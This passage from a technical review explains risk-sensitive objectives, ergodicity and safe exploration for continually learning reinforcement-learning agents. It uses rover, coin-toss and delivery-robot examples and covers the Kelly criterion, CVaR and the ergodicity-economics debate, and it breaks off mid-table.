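# Risk-sensitive objectives and safe exploration in continual reinforcement learning

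## Continual learning, risk and exploration: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward that follows each of its actions. In most research, designers train the agent and then stop its learning before putting it to use. In continual reinforcement learning, the agent keeps learning for as long as it runs, in surroundings where the best behaviour may keep changing, and a single irreversible mistake can prevent everything it might still have done. Researchers have tried two main ways of protecting such an agent. One is to have it maximise a risk-sensitive objective, which gives rare bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. The other is safe exploration, which changes how the agent tries unfamiliar actions so that it can learn about a danger without being harmed by it.

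*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a planetary rover as its motivating example. Engineers can train the rover under conditions that approximate Mars, but the real terrain will differ, the weather will vary and the rover's parts will wear. It will sometimes return to ground it has crossed before, and it should not have to relearn how to drive there. Damage to the rover could end the mission.

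### The decision problem, and two ways to add up reward

At each time step the rover is in some state, described by its position, its battery charge and the condition of its wheels. It takes an action, such as driving forward at a given speed, then arrives in a new state and receives a reward, say one point for each rock sample it analyses. The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the rover got there. A policy, π(a|s), is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

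To compare policies, one needs a score. The usual one is the expected discounted return:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

The symbol E stands for the average over all the ways the run could turn out. The discount factor γ shrinks each reward according to its distance in the future, which keeps the infinite sum finite. The alternative is the average reward, the reward per time step over an endless run:

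$$\bar r_\pi=\liminf_{k\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{k}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

(The "inf" covers runs whose average never settles; it takes the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.)

The choice between discounted return and average reward matters a lot for an agent that has to survive. Suppose the rover earns one point per step and γ is 0.99. If it runs forever, its discounted return is 100. If it is wrecked after 1,000 steps and earns nothing afterwards, its discounted return is about 99.996. At one step per minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours, so losing nearly the entire mission reduces the return by only about 0.004. The average reward is 1 for the rover that runs forever and 0 for the wrecked one. But average reward doesn't distinguish between a rover wrecked after ten minutes and one wrecked after ten years, since both score 0.

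Discounting is nevertheless the more popular choice. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call it problematic wherever the environment has no discounting of its own, as on Mars, where a sample collected next year is worth as much as one collected today. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) adds that in an endless task the start states may never recur, so the objective should not give them special weight. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021) argues that discounting introduces a short-sighted bias and that moving γ towards one does not remove the underlying problem. However, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) points out that once γ is close enough to one, any policy that is optimal under discounting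 is also optimal on average. These claims seem compatible, because the last one concerns only fully optimal policies, which a rover with a small computer will rarely find. How close γ must be to one also depends on the environment, which the rover does not yet know.

Both scores are averages over many imagined runs. The rover will have only one run, and a property called ergodicity determines whether the average describes it.

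Neither formula gives the values of p and r, so the rover has to explore, learning them by acting. A rover that has only driven on gravel has no data on whether the sand beside it is quicker or would bear its weight. The simplest exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, has the agent take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise take the action it currently estimates to be best. With ε at 0.1, one manoeuvre in ten is random on average, even beside a cliff. García and Fernández (2015) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods also ignore the risk of actions.

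### One life instead of many episodes

Most reinforcement learning avoids the problem by dividing experience into episodes. An episode lasts a limited number of steps, the agent's score is the sum of rewards over those steps, and then the simulator resets. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares this episodic formulation with the continuing one, in which the interaction never ends.

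Resets help an agent in ways that are easy to miss. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that a reset can refill resources, undo changes to the surroundings and rescue the agent from a bad position, and that it lets the agent sample the same opening situation repeatedly. A simulated rover can drive off a cliff ten thousand times and learn from the falls, but a real rover would not survive the first. Researchers also rely on resets for tuning, since they often choose an algorithm's settings by running whole lifetimes and keeping the best, which gives them information that an agent with one life cannot have. Dividing a rover's log into weeks does not create episodes for the rover if its damage carries over from one week to the next and it receives no signal at the boundary.

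*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) informally defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. The formal definition starts from a set of fixed policies among which the agent can move, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's weights. Some agents eventually settle on one of these policies. The problem is continual if none of the best agents ever settles.

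Their demonstration uses a small grid world with ten hidden versions, which differ in where the walls and rewards are. At each step the active version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, and the agent sees its own position but not which version is active. Two agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. One kept correcting its estimates by a constant fraction, 0.1. The other gradually shrank its corrections to zero, which makes sense in a world that stays the same. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept correcting earned more reward per step. Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising, and they measured only reward, not accidents.

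Whether a problem counts as continual depends partly on the agent. A program that has solved draughts has nothing left to learn, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) use this example in *Position* to mark the limit of their case for continual learning. A rover could also follow one fixed policy forever if it had a rule for every combination of terrain, weather and broken parts. No rover has enough memory for that, so it has to keep replacing what it knows.

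Behdin and colleagues call the prevailing practice "train-then-fix". AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a policy that its makers had trained beforehand and then held fixed. Some commercial systems keep learning after deployment. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, repeats a cycle of deployment and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours, and its makers report a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate with 21 per cent fewer suggestions. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system that matches riders to drivers and updates itself from live outcomes. The company ran extensive trials first because, as its engineers wrote, "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". These systems are good evidence that continual learning can be worthwhile, but weak evidence about rovers, because an error in these systems leads only to an unwanted suggestion or a late pick-up.

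### Luck, ignorance and change

The literature uses the word "risk" for several different troubles, and the remedies differ with them.

A slope can be risky for the rover because of chance, ignorance or change. In the first case, the rover has learned that one crossing in a hundred dislodges a stone and tips it over, and no amount of further data will remove that risk. In the second, the rover has never seen the slope and it is unclear whether the ground is firm, but a careful test would settle the matter. In the third, the rover had learned about the slope, but then a wheel seized, so the conditions it learned under have changed.

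*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from luck, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls them "internal" and "parametric" uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues illustrate the difference with an automated taxi. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings delay it at random, however long it has been in service. The taxi also starts each morning without information about which roads are busy that day, and gets it by driving. Very bad journeys tend to involve both kinds of uncertainty.

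Worn parts are only one kind of change. Behdin and colleagues include the seasons, goals that people revise after deployment, and changes the agent causes itself, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. They also include events unlike any the agent met in training, some of which are rare, very harmful ones that it wrongly treats as impossible.

A risk-sensitive objective mainly protects an agent against bad luck. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. The first policy collects only 44 in its worst run, while the second always gets 310. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, risking a return 266 points lower for an average gain of one point, while an agent that maximises its worst outcome chooses the second. Rojas and Lee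 (2025) write in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that work on continual reinforcement learning has looked almost exclusively at agents that maximise expected return.

To apply any such objective, the agent needs the probabilities, or at least enough experience to estimate them. In unfamiliar situations it has neither, so it needs to explore carefully. *SHAPO* (2026) describes safe exploration as dealing with epistemic uncertainty in regions where data are scarce. García and Fernández divide their field into methods that modify the objective and methods that modify the exploration, but they acknowledge that these categories overlap, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

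Rigter and colleagues show that one risk measure can cover both ignorance about the world and bad luck within it, provided that the agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each way the world might be. Their agent maximises the conditional value-at-risk of its total reward, which is the mean over a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes, across all those possible worlds. They prove that this is equivalent to playing against an adversary who can make bad worlds, or bad luck within each world, more probable, up to a combined limit. The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so anything with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. For example, if a rover's designers gave a certain kind of quicksand a prior probability of zero, the agent would take no precaution against it.

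Change weakens both remedies. The probabilities used in the objective become outdated, and ground the rover has carefully explored becomes unfamiliar again even though it looks the same. A continual learner therefore cannot do all its exploring early, while engineers are watching, and rely on the results afterwards.

### Mistakes that last, and the memory of them

A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent can enter but never leave. In a Markov decision process, every action available in a trap keeps the agent inside the set with probability one. An environment is called communicating if the agent can reach every state from every other state, so a communicating environment has no traps. Behdin and colleagues remark that the ability to revisit states is one of the standard assumptions that rarely hold in deployment.

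A trap can be harmless. A rover that slides down a one-way slope onto a plain full of interesting rocks will never get back up, but it may do very well there. Ordinary battery wear is also irreversible, strictly speaking. Designers fear the narrower case of a catastrophe, an outcome that nobody can undo and that permanently ends or cripples the agent's task or harms others. Catastrophes are hard for an agent to learn from because the reward on the step when the rover tips over may be no worse than on any other step. The loss is all the rewards that would have followed, and a rover that no longer works can't learn from missing them.

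The agent must therefore learn about danger mostly from sources other than the disaster itself, and it must retain that knowledge. Stability is the ability to retain what it has learned, and plasticity is the ability to keep learning. (Plasticity also has a formal measure, based on how much observations influence later actions.) Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier competence caused by later training. "Catastrophic" refers to the sharpness of the loss, not to danger, so the term also applies to a rover that forgets how to photograph rocks. The opposite failure is loss of plasticity, in which the accumulated effects of earlier learning make the agent progressively less able to learn anything new.

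Meinert and colleagues stress that stability depends on whether an update harms an ability the agent still needs, not on whether anything changes. A rover that discards the map of a collapsed crater, for example, loses nothing it needs. A larger memory does not remove the need to choose what to update. Even an agent that keeps its estimates in a simple table has to decide which entries should follow present conditions and which should stay fixed, and any choice involves a trade-off.

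The tension is sharper for safety than for performance. Suppose the rover learned in its first year to drive slowly across sand. It then spends eight months on bedrock, where speed is harmless, and each update moves its policy a little towards faster driving. A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of weights, so those updates can gradually erase what the rover learned about sand while it is nowhere near any. When it returns to the dunes, it drives in at full speed. A rover that hardly changes its policy is also at risk. Suppose it learned, with six sound wheels, that it could hold a slope of twenty degrees. If one wheel seizes, it climbs the next such slope exactly as before, even though this is now dangerous.

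Caution is also hard to maintain through experience alone. Meinert and colleagues stress that an agent's own policy determines which situations and outcomes it encounters. A rover that always slows down for sand therefore seems bound to collect plenty of evidence that slowing down takes time and none that it prevents accidents. Even a temporary loss of caution can do harm. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on an earlier task drops sharply when a new one begins and later recovers. The drop does no physical damage in a simulator, but a real rover could tip over before its performance recovers. Coursey and colleagues consider it unclear whether a continual learner will reliably remember its safety constraints (limits on expected harms such as tipping over) after adapting to something new, and whether a method designed to respect such constraints will itself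 forget when conditions change.

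## A coin-toss game and a delivery robot: when the highest expected reward leads to ruin

In some problems, almost no run comes near the expected return. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* with two examples simple enough to solve by hand. In one, an agent plays a betting game in which its wealth rises on average but falls in nearly every run that lasts long enough. In the other, a delivery robot earns more per trip on a route that will eventually destroy it.

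### A favourable bet that loses money

The agent starts with a wealth of 100. In each round it stakes a fraction α of what it has on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent of the stake to its wealth, and tails takes away 40 per cent. One round therefore multiplies wealth by either 1 + 0.5α or 1 − 0.4α, and the expected wealth after T rounds is

$$\mathbb{E}[W_T]=100\,(1+0.05\,\alpha)^T$$

This is largest at α = 1, where it grows by 5 per cent a round, so an agent that maximises expected return should stake everything every time.

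After two rounds at full stake, the agent has 225 if it tosses two heads, 90 if it tosses one head and one tail in either order, and 36 if it tosses two tails. These four equally likely results average 110.25, as the formula predicts, but three of them leave the agent poorer than it began. Over a long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Typical wealth is therefore multiplied by √0.9 per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. To finish ahead, the agent needs heads on about 56 per cent of its tosses. The chance of that is roughly 14 per cent over 100 rounds and one in 7,000 over 1,000 rounds.

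The mean keeps growing because the few lucky runs end with enormous sums. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) prove more generally that, over a long horizon, an investor's expected utility depends on only one or two frequencies of good and bad years. For most utility functions, the investor will almost certainly never see these frequencies. In the coin toss at full stake, the frequency that determines the mean is about 71 per cent heads. The probability of 714 or more heads in 1,000 tosses is below one in 10⁴⁰, so an agent that maximises expected wealth is in effect planning for something that will almost certainly not happen.

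Suppose the agent instead maximises the growth rate of its wealth in a single long run. The logarithm of its wealth is a sum of independent terms, one per round, so by the law of large numbers the average change per round settles at

$$g(\alpha)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5\alpha)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4\alpha)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.1\alpha-0.2\alpha^2)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.1 − 0.4α = 0, so the best stake is α = 0.25. At that stake g is ½ ln 1.0125, and typical wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. This rule for choosing the stake is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly proposed in 1956. The growth rate falls back to zero at α = 0.5, and above that typical wealth shrinks, even though every bet is favourable. After 1,000 rounds, an agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth each round typically has about 50,000, compared with about 10⁻²¹ for an agent that stakes everything.

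The losses in this game come from compounding alone. The game has no trap in the strict sense, because wealth never reaches zero and a long enough lucky streak would restore it.

### A robot that takes the short way through a crowd

The delivery robot does face a trap. It earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. If a fatal trip counts as zero, a direct trip earns 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on average, compared with 80 for a safe one.

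Over a lifetime, however, the safe route earns more. A robot that always goes through the crowd completes 99 deliveries on average, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

Whether a discounting agent notices depends on its discount factor. If δ is the discount factor per trip, the two routes are worth

$$V_{\text{direct}}=\frac{89.1}{1-0.99\,\delta},\qquad V_{\text{safe}}=\frac{80}{1-\delta}$$

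The direct route has the higher value when 89.1(1 − δ) > 80(1 − 0.99δ), which simplifies to 9.1 > 9.9δ, so the agent goes through the crowd whenever δ is below about 0.92. Here δ is the discount per trip, but designers generally discount per time step. Because the direct route is also twice as fast, it has the higher value for any per-step discount factor below about 0.999, if each trip's points arrive when it ends. Even a robot with γ = 0.99, which seems far-sighted, would therefore go through the crowd.

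Average reward correctly ranks the safe route above the direct one. A robot that always takes the direct route is eventually destroyed with probability one, so its average reward per trip over an endless run is 0, compared with 80 on the safe route.

However, this holds only if the safe route is perfectly safe. If it carries a more realistic one-in-a-million risk per trip, the robot will eventually be destroyed on either route. Both average rewards are then zero, as with the wrecked rovers, even though the robot lasts about a million trips on the safe route and about 100 on the other.

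The condition for lasting survival is stricter than a low risk at each step. Let h_t be the probability that the robot perishes at step t, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving the first n steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

If no h_t equals one, this product stays above some positive number forever if and only if the sum of the h_t is finite. If the sum is infinite, the robot's chance of surviving forever is zero, because 1 − h ≤ e⁻ʰ and so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum. If the sum is finite, then after some step the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The robot has a positive chance of reaching that step and, once there, a better than even chance of surviving forever.

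A hazard that shrinks towards zero may still be too high. If h_t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If h_t is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of surviving tends to one half. An agent that keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate near a cliff cannot meet the condition. For a machine with a planned lifetime, survival depends on the sum of the hazards over that lifetime. A hazard of one in a million per step, over 100,000 steps, leaves a survival chance of about 90 per cent.

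### One irreversible choice

Average reward protects the robot when a perfectly safe route exists, but it is not the right objective for every agent that has to last. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking 1 point per step for ever and gambling once, with a 40 per cent chance of getting 3 points per step for ever and a 60 per cent chance of getting nothing for ever.

The expected average reward of the gamble is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so an agent that maximises average reward gambles and has a 60 per cent chance of being left with nothing. An agent that maximises discounted reward also gambles, whatever the discount factor, because discounting multiplies both expected rewards by 1/(1 − γ). The gamble even meets the condition for lasting survival, since its hazard is 0.6 at the first step and zero afterwards, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of surviving for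 ever.

The robot faces a 1 per cent risk of ruin on every trip, so over an endless run ruin is certain and the expected long-run average reward is zero. The gambler takes its risk only once, and its long-run average is then either 3 or 0. The expected value is 1.2, although no agent ever gets that average.

Baumann and colleagues make a similar point about the coin toss. Average-reward methods still take an expectation over runs before letting time go to infinity. In the coin toss, this removes the randomness that causes ruin, so the agent again stakes everything. Baumann and colleagues also describe a milder version of the one-time gamble, in which chance decides whether the delivery robot works in a small town or a big city. The danger differs between the two, so a policy that does best on average across both may be wrong in each.

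### Ergodic rewards and ergodic Markov chains

Under the definition that Baumann and colleagues use, a reward process is ergodic if the expected reward at every time step equals the average over time in any one endless run, with probability one:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}\qquad\text{for every step } t \text{ and run } i$$

The left side is an average over infinitely many parallel agents at one moment, and the right side is an average over time for agent i. Few systems satisfy this equality from the first step, because most start in some special condition and then settle down. A weaker property, asymptotic ergodicity, requires only that the two averages agree in the limit of late time steps.

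Most of the reinforcement-learning literature uses "ergodic" in a different sense. Fixing the policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, which is ergodic if every state can lead to every other and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle. This definition concerns how the agent moves among states and does not depend on the rewards.

Baumann and colleagues prove two links between ergodic chains and ergodic rewards, for environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and rewards that depend only on the current transition. An ergodic chain that starts from its long-run distribution of states produces an ergodic reward process. A chain that does not cycle, and that ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts, produces an asymptotically ergodic one. However, an ergodic reward process does not imply an ergodic chain. If an agent stays in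 its first state forever and collects one point per step, its reward process is ergodic even if the chain is not.

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, also gives an example in the opposite direction, which seems to be mistaken. The agent moves at random between a state worth +1 and a state worth −1, and the paper calls the rewards non-ergodic because the variance of their total grows without limit. The total's typical distance from zero does grow, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so the average reward per step still converges to zero, which is also the expected reward. The theorem in the 2026 paper covers this case and gives the same answer.

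The two theorems also explain the difference between the robot and the gambler. A robot that always takes the direct route always ends up in the same absorbing state, destroyed. Its reward process is therefore asymptotically ergodic, with both averages tending to zero, so average reward is a correct measure of how well it does. The gamble leads to two groups of states that cannot be reached from each other, so its rewards are not ergodic even asymptotically. The coin toss falls outside the theorems because each reward depends on all the wealth accumulated so far. Including wealth in the state does not help, because wealth never settles into a stable distribution.

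The theorems also do not cover environments whose transition probabilities keep changing. Such environments are usual in continual reinforcement learning, so a designer cannot assume that expected rewards describe what a single agent will experience.

### Changing what the agent maximises

Researchers have proposed three remedies, all of which try to make the agent care about growth over time in a single run.

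The first is to transform the return. In the coin toss, the logarithm of wealth changes each round by an independent amount drawn from the same distribution, so its expected change equals its long-run average change. An ordinary algorithm that maximises the expected change in the logarithm therefore also maximises growth. In the 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. They trained each agent on 100,000 episodes, then ran the policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting with a wealth of 100.

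| What PPO maximised | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed reward | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The mean of 115 in the first row is small because it comes from few runs. Over a million runs of the same policy, the mean rose to about 48,000, because a million runs include some extremely lucky ones. The agent also met such runs in training and learned from them to value risky stakes. The second row is well below the best possible median of about 50,000, which a constant stake of a quarter would give. A constant stake of about a tenth would produce roughly the figures in the table, so PPO probably learned to be more cautious than is best for growth. Some agents trained on the logarithm stopped betting altogether, as did those trained with a risk-averse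 exponential criterion.

The third row matters most for reinforcement learning, where the agent does not know the rules in advance. The algorithm records a run and fits a smooth curve v(u) to the squared size of the next change in return when the current return is u. It then computes

$$h(x)=\int^{x}\frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

This transformation is flat where returns vary widely and steep where they vary little, so the transformed changes have about the same spread everywhere. In the coin toss, the size of a change is proportional to current wealth, so the square root of v(u) is a constant times u, and the integral is a logarithm. The algorithm therefore finds the right transformation without being given the rules.

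However, the agent first collected its data by playing a run at full stake, which is the ruinous policy. This is harmless in a simulator but could ruin an agent with only one life. The method also needs a complete record of returns before it can update the policy, so it suits separate episodes better than a single continuing life.

The team then applied the idea to two standard simulations, using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates a policy after each complete episode. To test the policies' robustness, they changed the simulated equipment after training. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they doubled both the pole's length and the length of the test episodes. The transformed version did slightly better than the ordinary one. In reacher, where a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, they lengthened one link by half. Only the transformed version still worked,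 while the ordinary one ended close to the minimum reward. These results come from five runs each, and they show robustness to altered equipment, which is related to survival but not the same.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid the need for a separate transformation by adding a growth term to the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\Big\{(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\lambda\,G_\pi\Big\},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

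Here G is the growth rate over time of a single run, and λ is its weight. When rewards multiply, as in the coin toss, the geometric mean of the growth factors estimates G. In general the agent doesn't know how its rewards behave, so Sheng and Baumann substitute an estimate that adds up the rewards over a window of N steps and takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value, keeping the total's sign. The agent can compute this without waiting for an episode to end.

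With λ = 1, the method learns a winning stake in the coin toss. Sheng and Baumann also tested it on cart-pole, with a window of five steps, and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with a window of two. It beat ordinary multi-step learning for every non-zero λ they tried in Lunar Lander and for most values in cart-pole. But the substitute is a questionable guide to danger because the root shrinks the worst losses most. With a window of two, a loss of 100 points counts as 10 and a loss of 10,000 counts as 100. The theory also assumes that every state can lead to every other, which rules out destruction. The method handles only a limited set of discrete actions, and a designer has to tune both λ and N.

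The third remedy is to change the training but keep the same objective. In the 2026 paper, Baumann and colleagues describe agents that choose between a safe action and a risky one, each of which multiplies their wealth by some factor. Agents that train on one choice at a time learn to compare expected values, while agents that make the same choice repeatedly within an episode, with their wealth carried over, learn to compare growth rates.

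Suppose the safe action leaves wealth unchanged and the risky one multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6, as in the coin toss. The risky action has the higher expected value if the chance of losing is below about 56 per cent, but the higher growth rate only if that chance is below about 44 per cent. A fair coin falls between these thresholds, so an agent that maximises expected value takes the bet and one that maximises growth declines it.

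The repeated version works because very lucky runs become so rare over a long episode that the agent hardly ever sees one in training, and the average it observes moves towards the typical result. The remedy therefore seems to depend on limited experience. With enough training runs, the lucky ones would reappear and pull the agent back towards expected value, much as they did for PPO. The remedy also requires that the agent can face the same choice repeatedly, which is impossible when the choice is irreversible.

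None of the three remedies settles whether to take the one-time gamble between 3 points per step and nothing. Each run of the gamble yields a steady reward of one amount or the other, so the runs share no growth rate, and no transformation that increases with reward can make the two outcomes equal. The designer has to decide how much a 60 per cent chance of ruin should count against a 40 per cent chance of tripled reward, and conditional value-at-risk is one way to express that decision. So far, researchers have tried the three remedies only in simple simulations, and Baumann and colleagues call them starting points. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how far an ordinary benchmark departs from ergodicity, so it is hard to know where the remedies are needed.

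### Does growth deserve special authority?

All three remedies assume that an agent should maximise growth in a single long run. Economists have disputed this for decades, usually in terms of expected utility. In that theory an agent maximises the expected value of u(W), where the function u describes how much each level of wealth W is worth to it. Different functions lead to different stakes in the coin toss:

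| Utility of wealth W | Best stake α |
|---|---|
| W | 1 |
| √W | 0.5 |
| ln W | 0.25 |
| −1/W | about 0.125 |

The growth-optimal agent is the one in the third row. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) states that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility with a particular utility function, which is the logarithm of wealth when gains multiply and wealth itself when they add. An agent with the square-root function stakes half its wealth, and its typical wealth doesn't grow. This isn't a reasoning error, because the agent values rare large wins more than the growth-optimal agent does.

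Paul Samuelson made this objection to Kelly's rule in his 1971 paper *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*. He accepted that over a long enough sequence the growth-maximiser is virtually certain to finish richer than its rivals. But he denied that this makes its strategy optimal for any finite sequence, because the small chance that a rival finishes richer may involve sums large enough to matter to someone with a different utility function. Eden and colleagues work out what such people would do, but decline to judge whether anyone should let such unlikely events decide their strategy.

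Ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, has revived Kelly's side of the argument. Its supporters object that utility theory is circular because economists fit a utility function to someone's choices and then derive the same choices from it. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) instead derives caution from how wealth changes over time, without appealing to psychology. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) adds that expected utility is often irrelevant to a decision-maker, because no one experiences an average over parallel lives.

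Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, reply that this is the old growth rule with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that the rule is incompatible with expected utility theory and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can do without psychology. The incompatibility arises because the growth rule uses the logarithm, itself a utility function, in one kind of game and plain wealth in another, whereas someone with a fixed utility function would use the same one in both.

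In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ford has also questioned whether repetition should matter as much as it does in the programme. Two rounds of the coin toss at full stake are equivalent to a single bet with a 25 per cent chance of losing 64 per cent of one's wealth, a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of gaining 125 per cent. If the growth rule applies to the repeated game and expected value to one-off bets, it is unclear which applies to this bet. *The Peters Paradox* goes further, arguing that ergodicity has nothing to do with the result. It attributes the rising and falling curves in the coin toss to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average.

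In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) argue that Ford and Kay misread the theory as applying only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They say that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and that laboratory experiments have found cases where the model predicts people's choices better than expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that their criticism remains unanswered.

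The experiments bear on how people behave, not on what a robot should maximise. In their 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues regard the lack of psychology as an advantage here, since a machine has no psyche. But the machine's designers do have preferences, and choosing the logarithm expresses their preference for a good typical run over a rare jackpot. Most designers would probably share that preference for a single expensive robot. They could then use the growth rule wherever gains compound, without accepting that it is the only rational rule.

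The rule is less helpful when outright destruction is possible. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent maximising the expected logarithm of wealth rejects any option with even a tiny chance of leaving it with nothing. Ford objects that treating ruin as a special category would count against every option, because an asteroid might strike whatever anyone does. If every option carries some chance of total loss, they all score minus infinity, and the rule cannot identify the least dangerous one.

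## Optimising the worst outcomes: risk measures for a lifelong learner

A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number that reflects more than its mean. A designer can use it to state in advance how much a chance of ruin should count against a chance of gain, which the growth rule does not settle for a choice made only once. The designer also has to decide what to measure, because the same formula can lead to very different behaviour when applied to the agent's lifetime total reward than when applied to the reward at each step.

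### Variance, exponentials and tails

The simplest risk-sensitive objective subtracts a penalty for spread:

$$J_\lambda(X)=\mathbb{E}[X]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(X),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Here X is the outcome, such as the average reward over a lifetime. The weakness of this objective is that it penalises outcomes above the mean as heavily as those equally far below it. With λ = 1, an agent prefers a certain 1 point to a fair coin toss between 1 point and 5, even though the toss never gives less than 1 point, because the toss has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.

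The exponential criterion, also called the entropic risk measure, avoids this mistake:

$$\rho_\beta(X)=-\frac1\beta\,\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X}\right],\qquad \beta>0$$

For small β, the entropic criterion is close to the mean return minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, the worst outcomes dominate the average of e^(−βX), because this term increases very quickly as the return X falls. The criterion also transforms returns, and Baumann and colleagues point out that for particular reward dynamics such transformations match those that make rewards ergodic.

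Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) looks only at the lower tail. It starts from the value-at-risk (VaR), the threshold that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(X)=\sup\{x: P(X\le x)\le\tau\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X)=\frac1\tau\int_0^\tau \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du$$

With τ = 0.25, CVaR is the mean of the worst quarter of outcomes. It approaches the ordinary mean as τ approaches 1 and the worst case as τ approaches 0. CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it meets four requirements. *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs* (Wang and Delage, 2025) lists them for costs, and they carry over to rewards with the signs reversed. An option that does at least as well as another in every case never scores lower. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score, and doubling every outcome doubles the score. Splitting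 a stake between two prospects scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores, weighted by the split. The exponential criterion fails only the doubling requirement.

The one-time gamble, in which the agent gives up a guaranteed 1 point per step for either 3 or nothing, shows how much these objectives differ. The table gives the gamble's score when the chance of ruin is 60 per cent, as before, and when it is 4 per cent. The guaranteed option scores 1 under every objective.

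| Objective | 60 per cent chance of ruin | 4 per cent chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected average reward | 1.2 | 2.88 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | −0.96 | 2.53 |
| Lifetime CVaR, τ = 0.25 | 0 | 2.52 |
| Long-run exponential criterion, any β | 0 | 0 |

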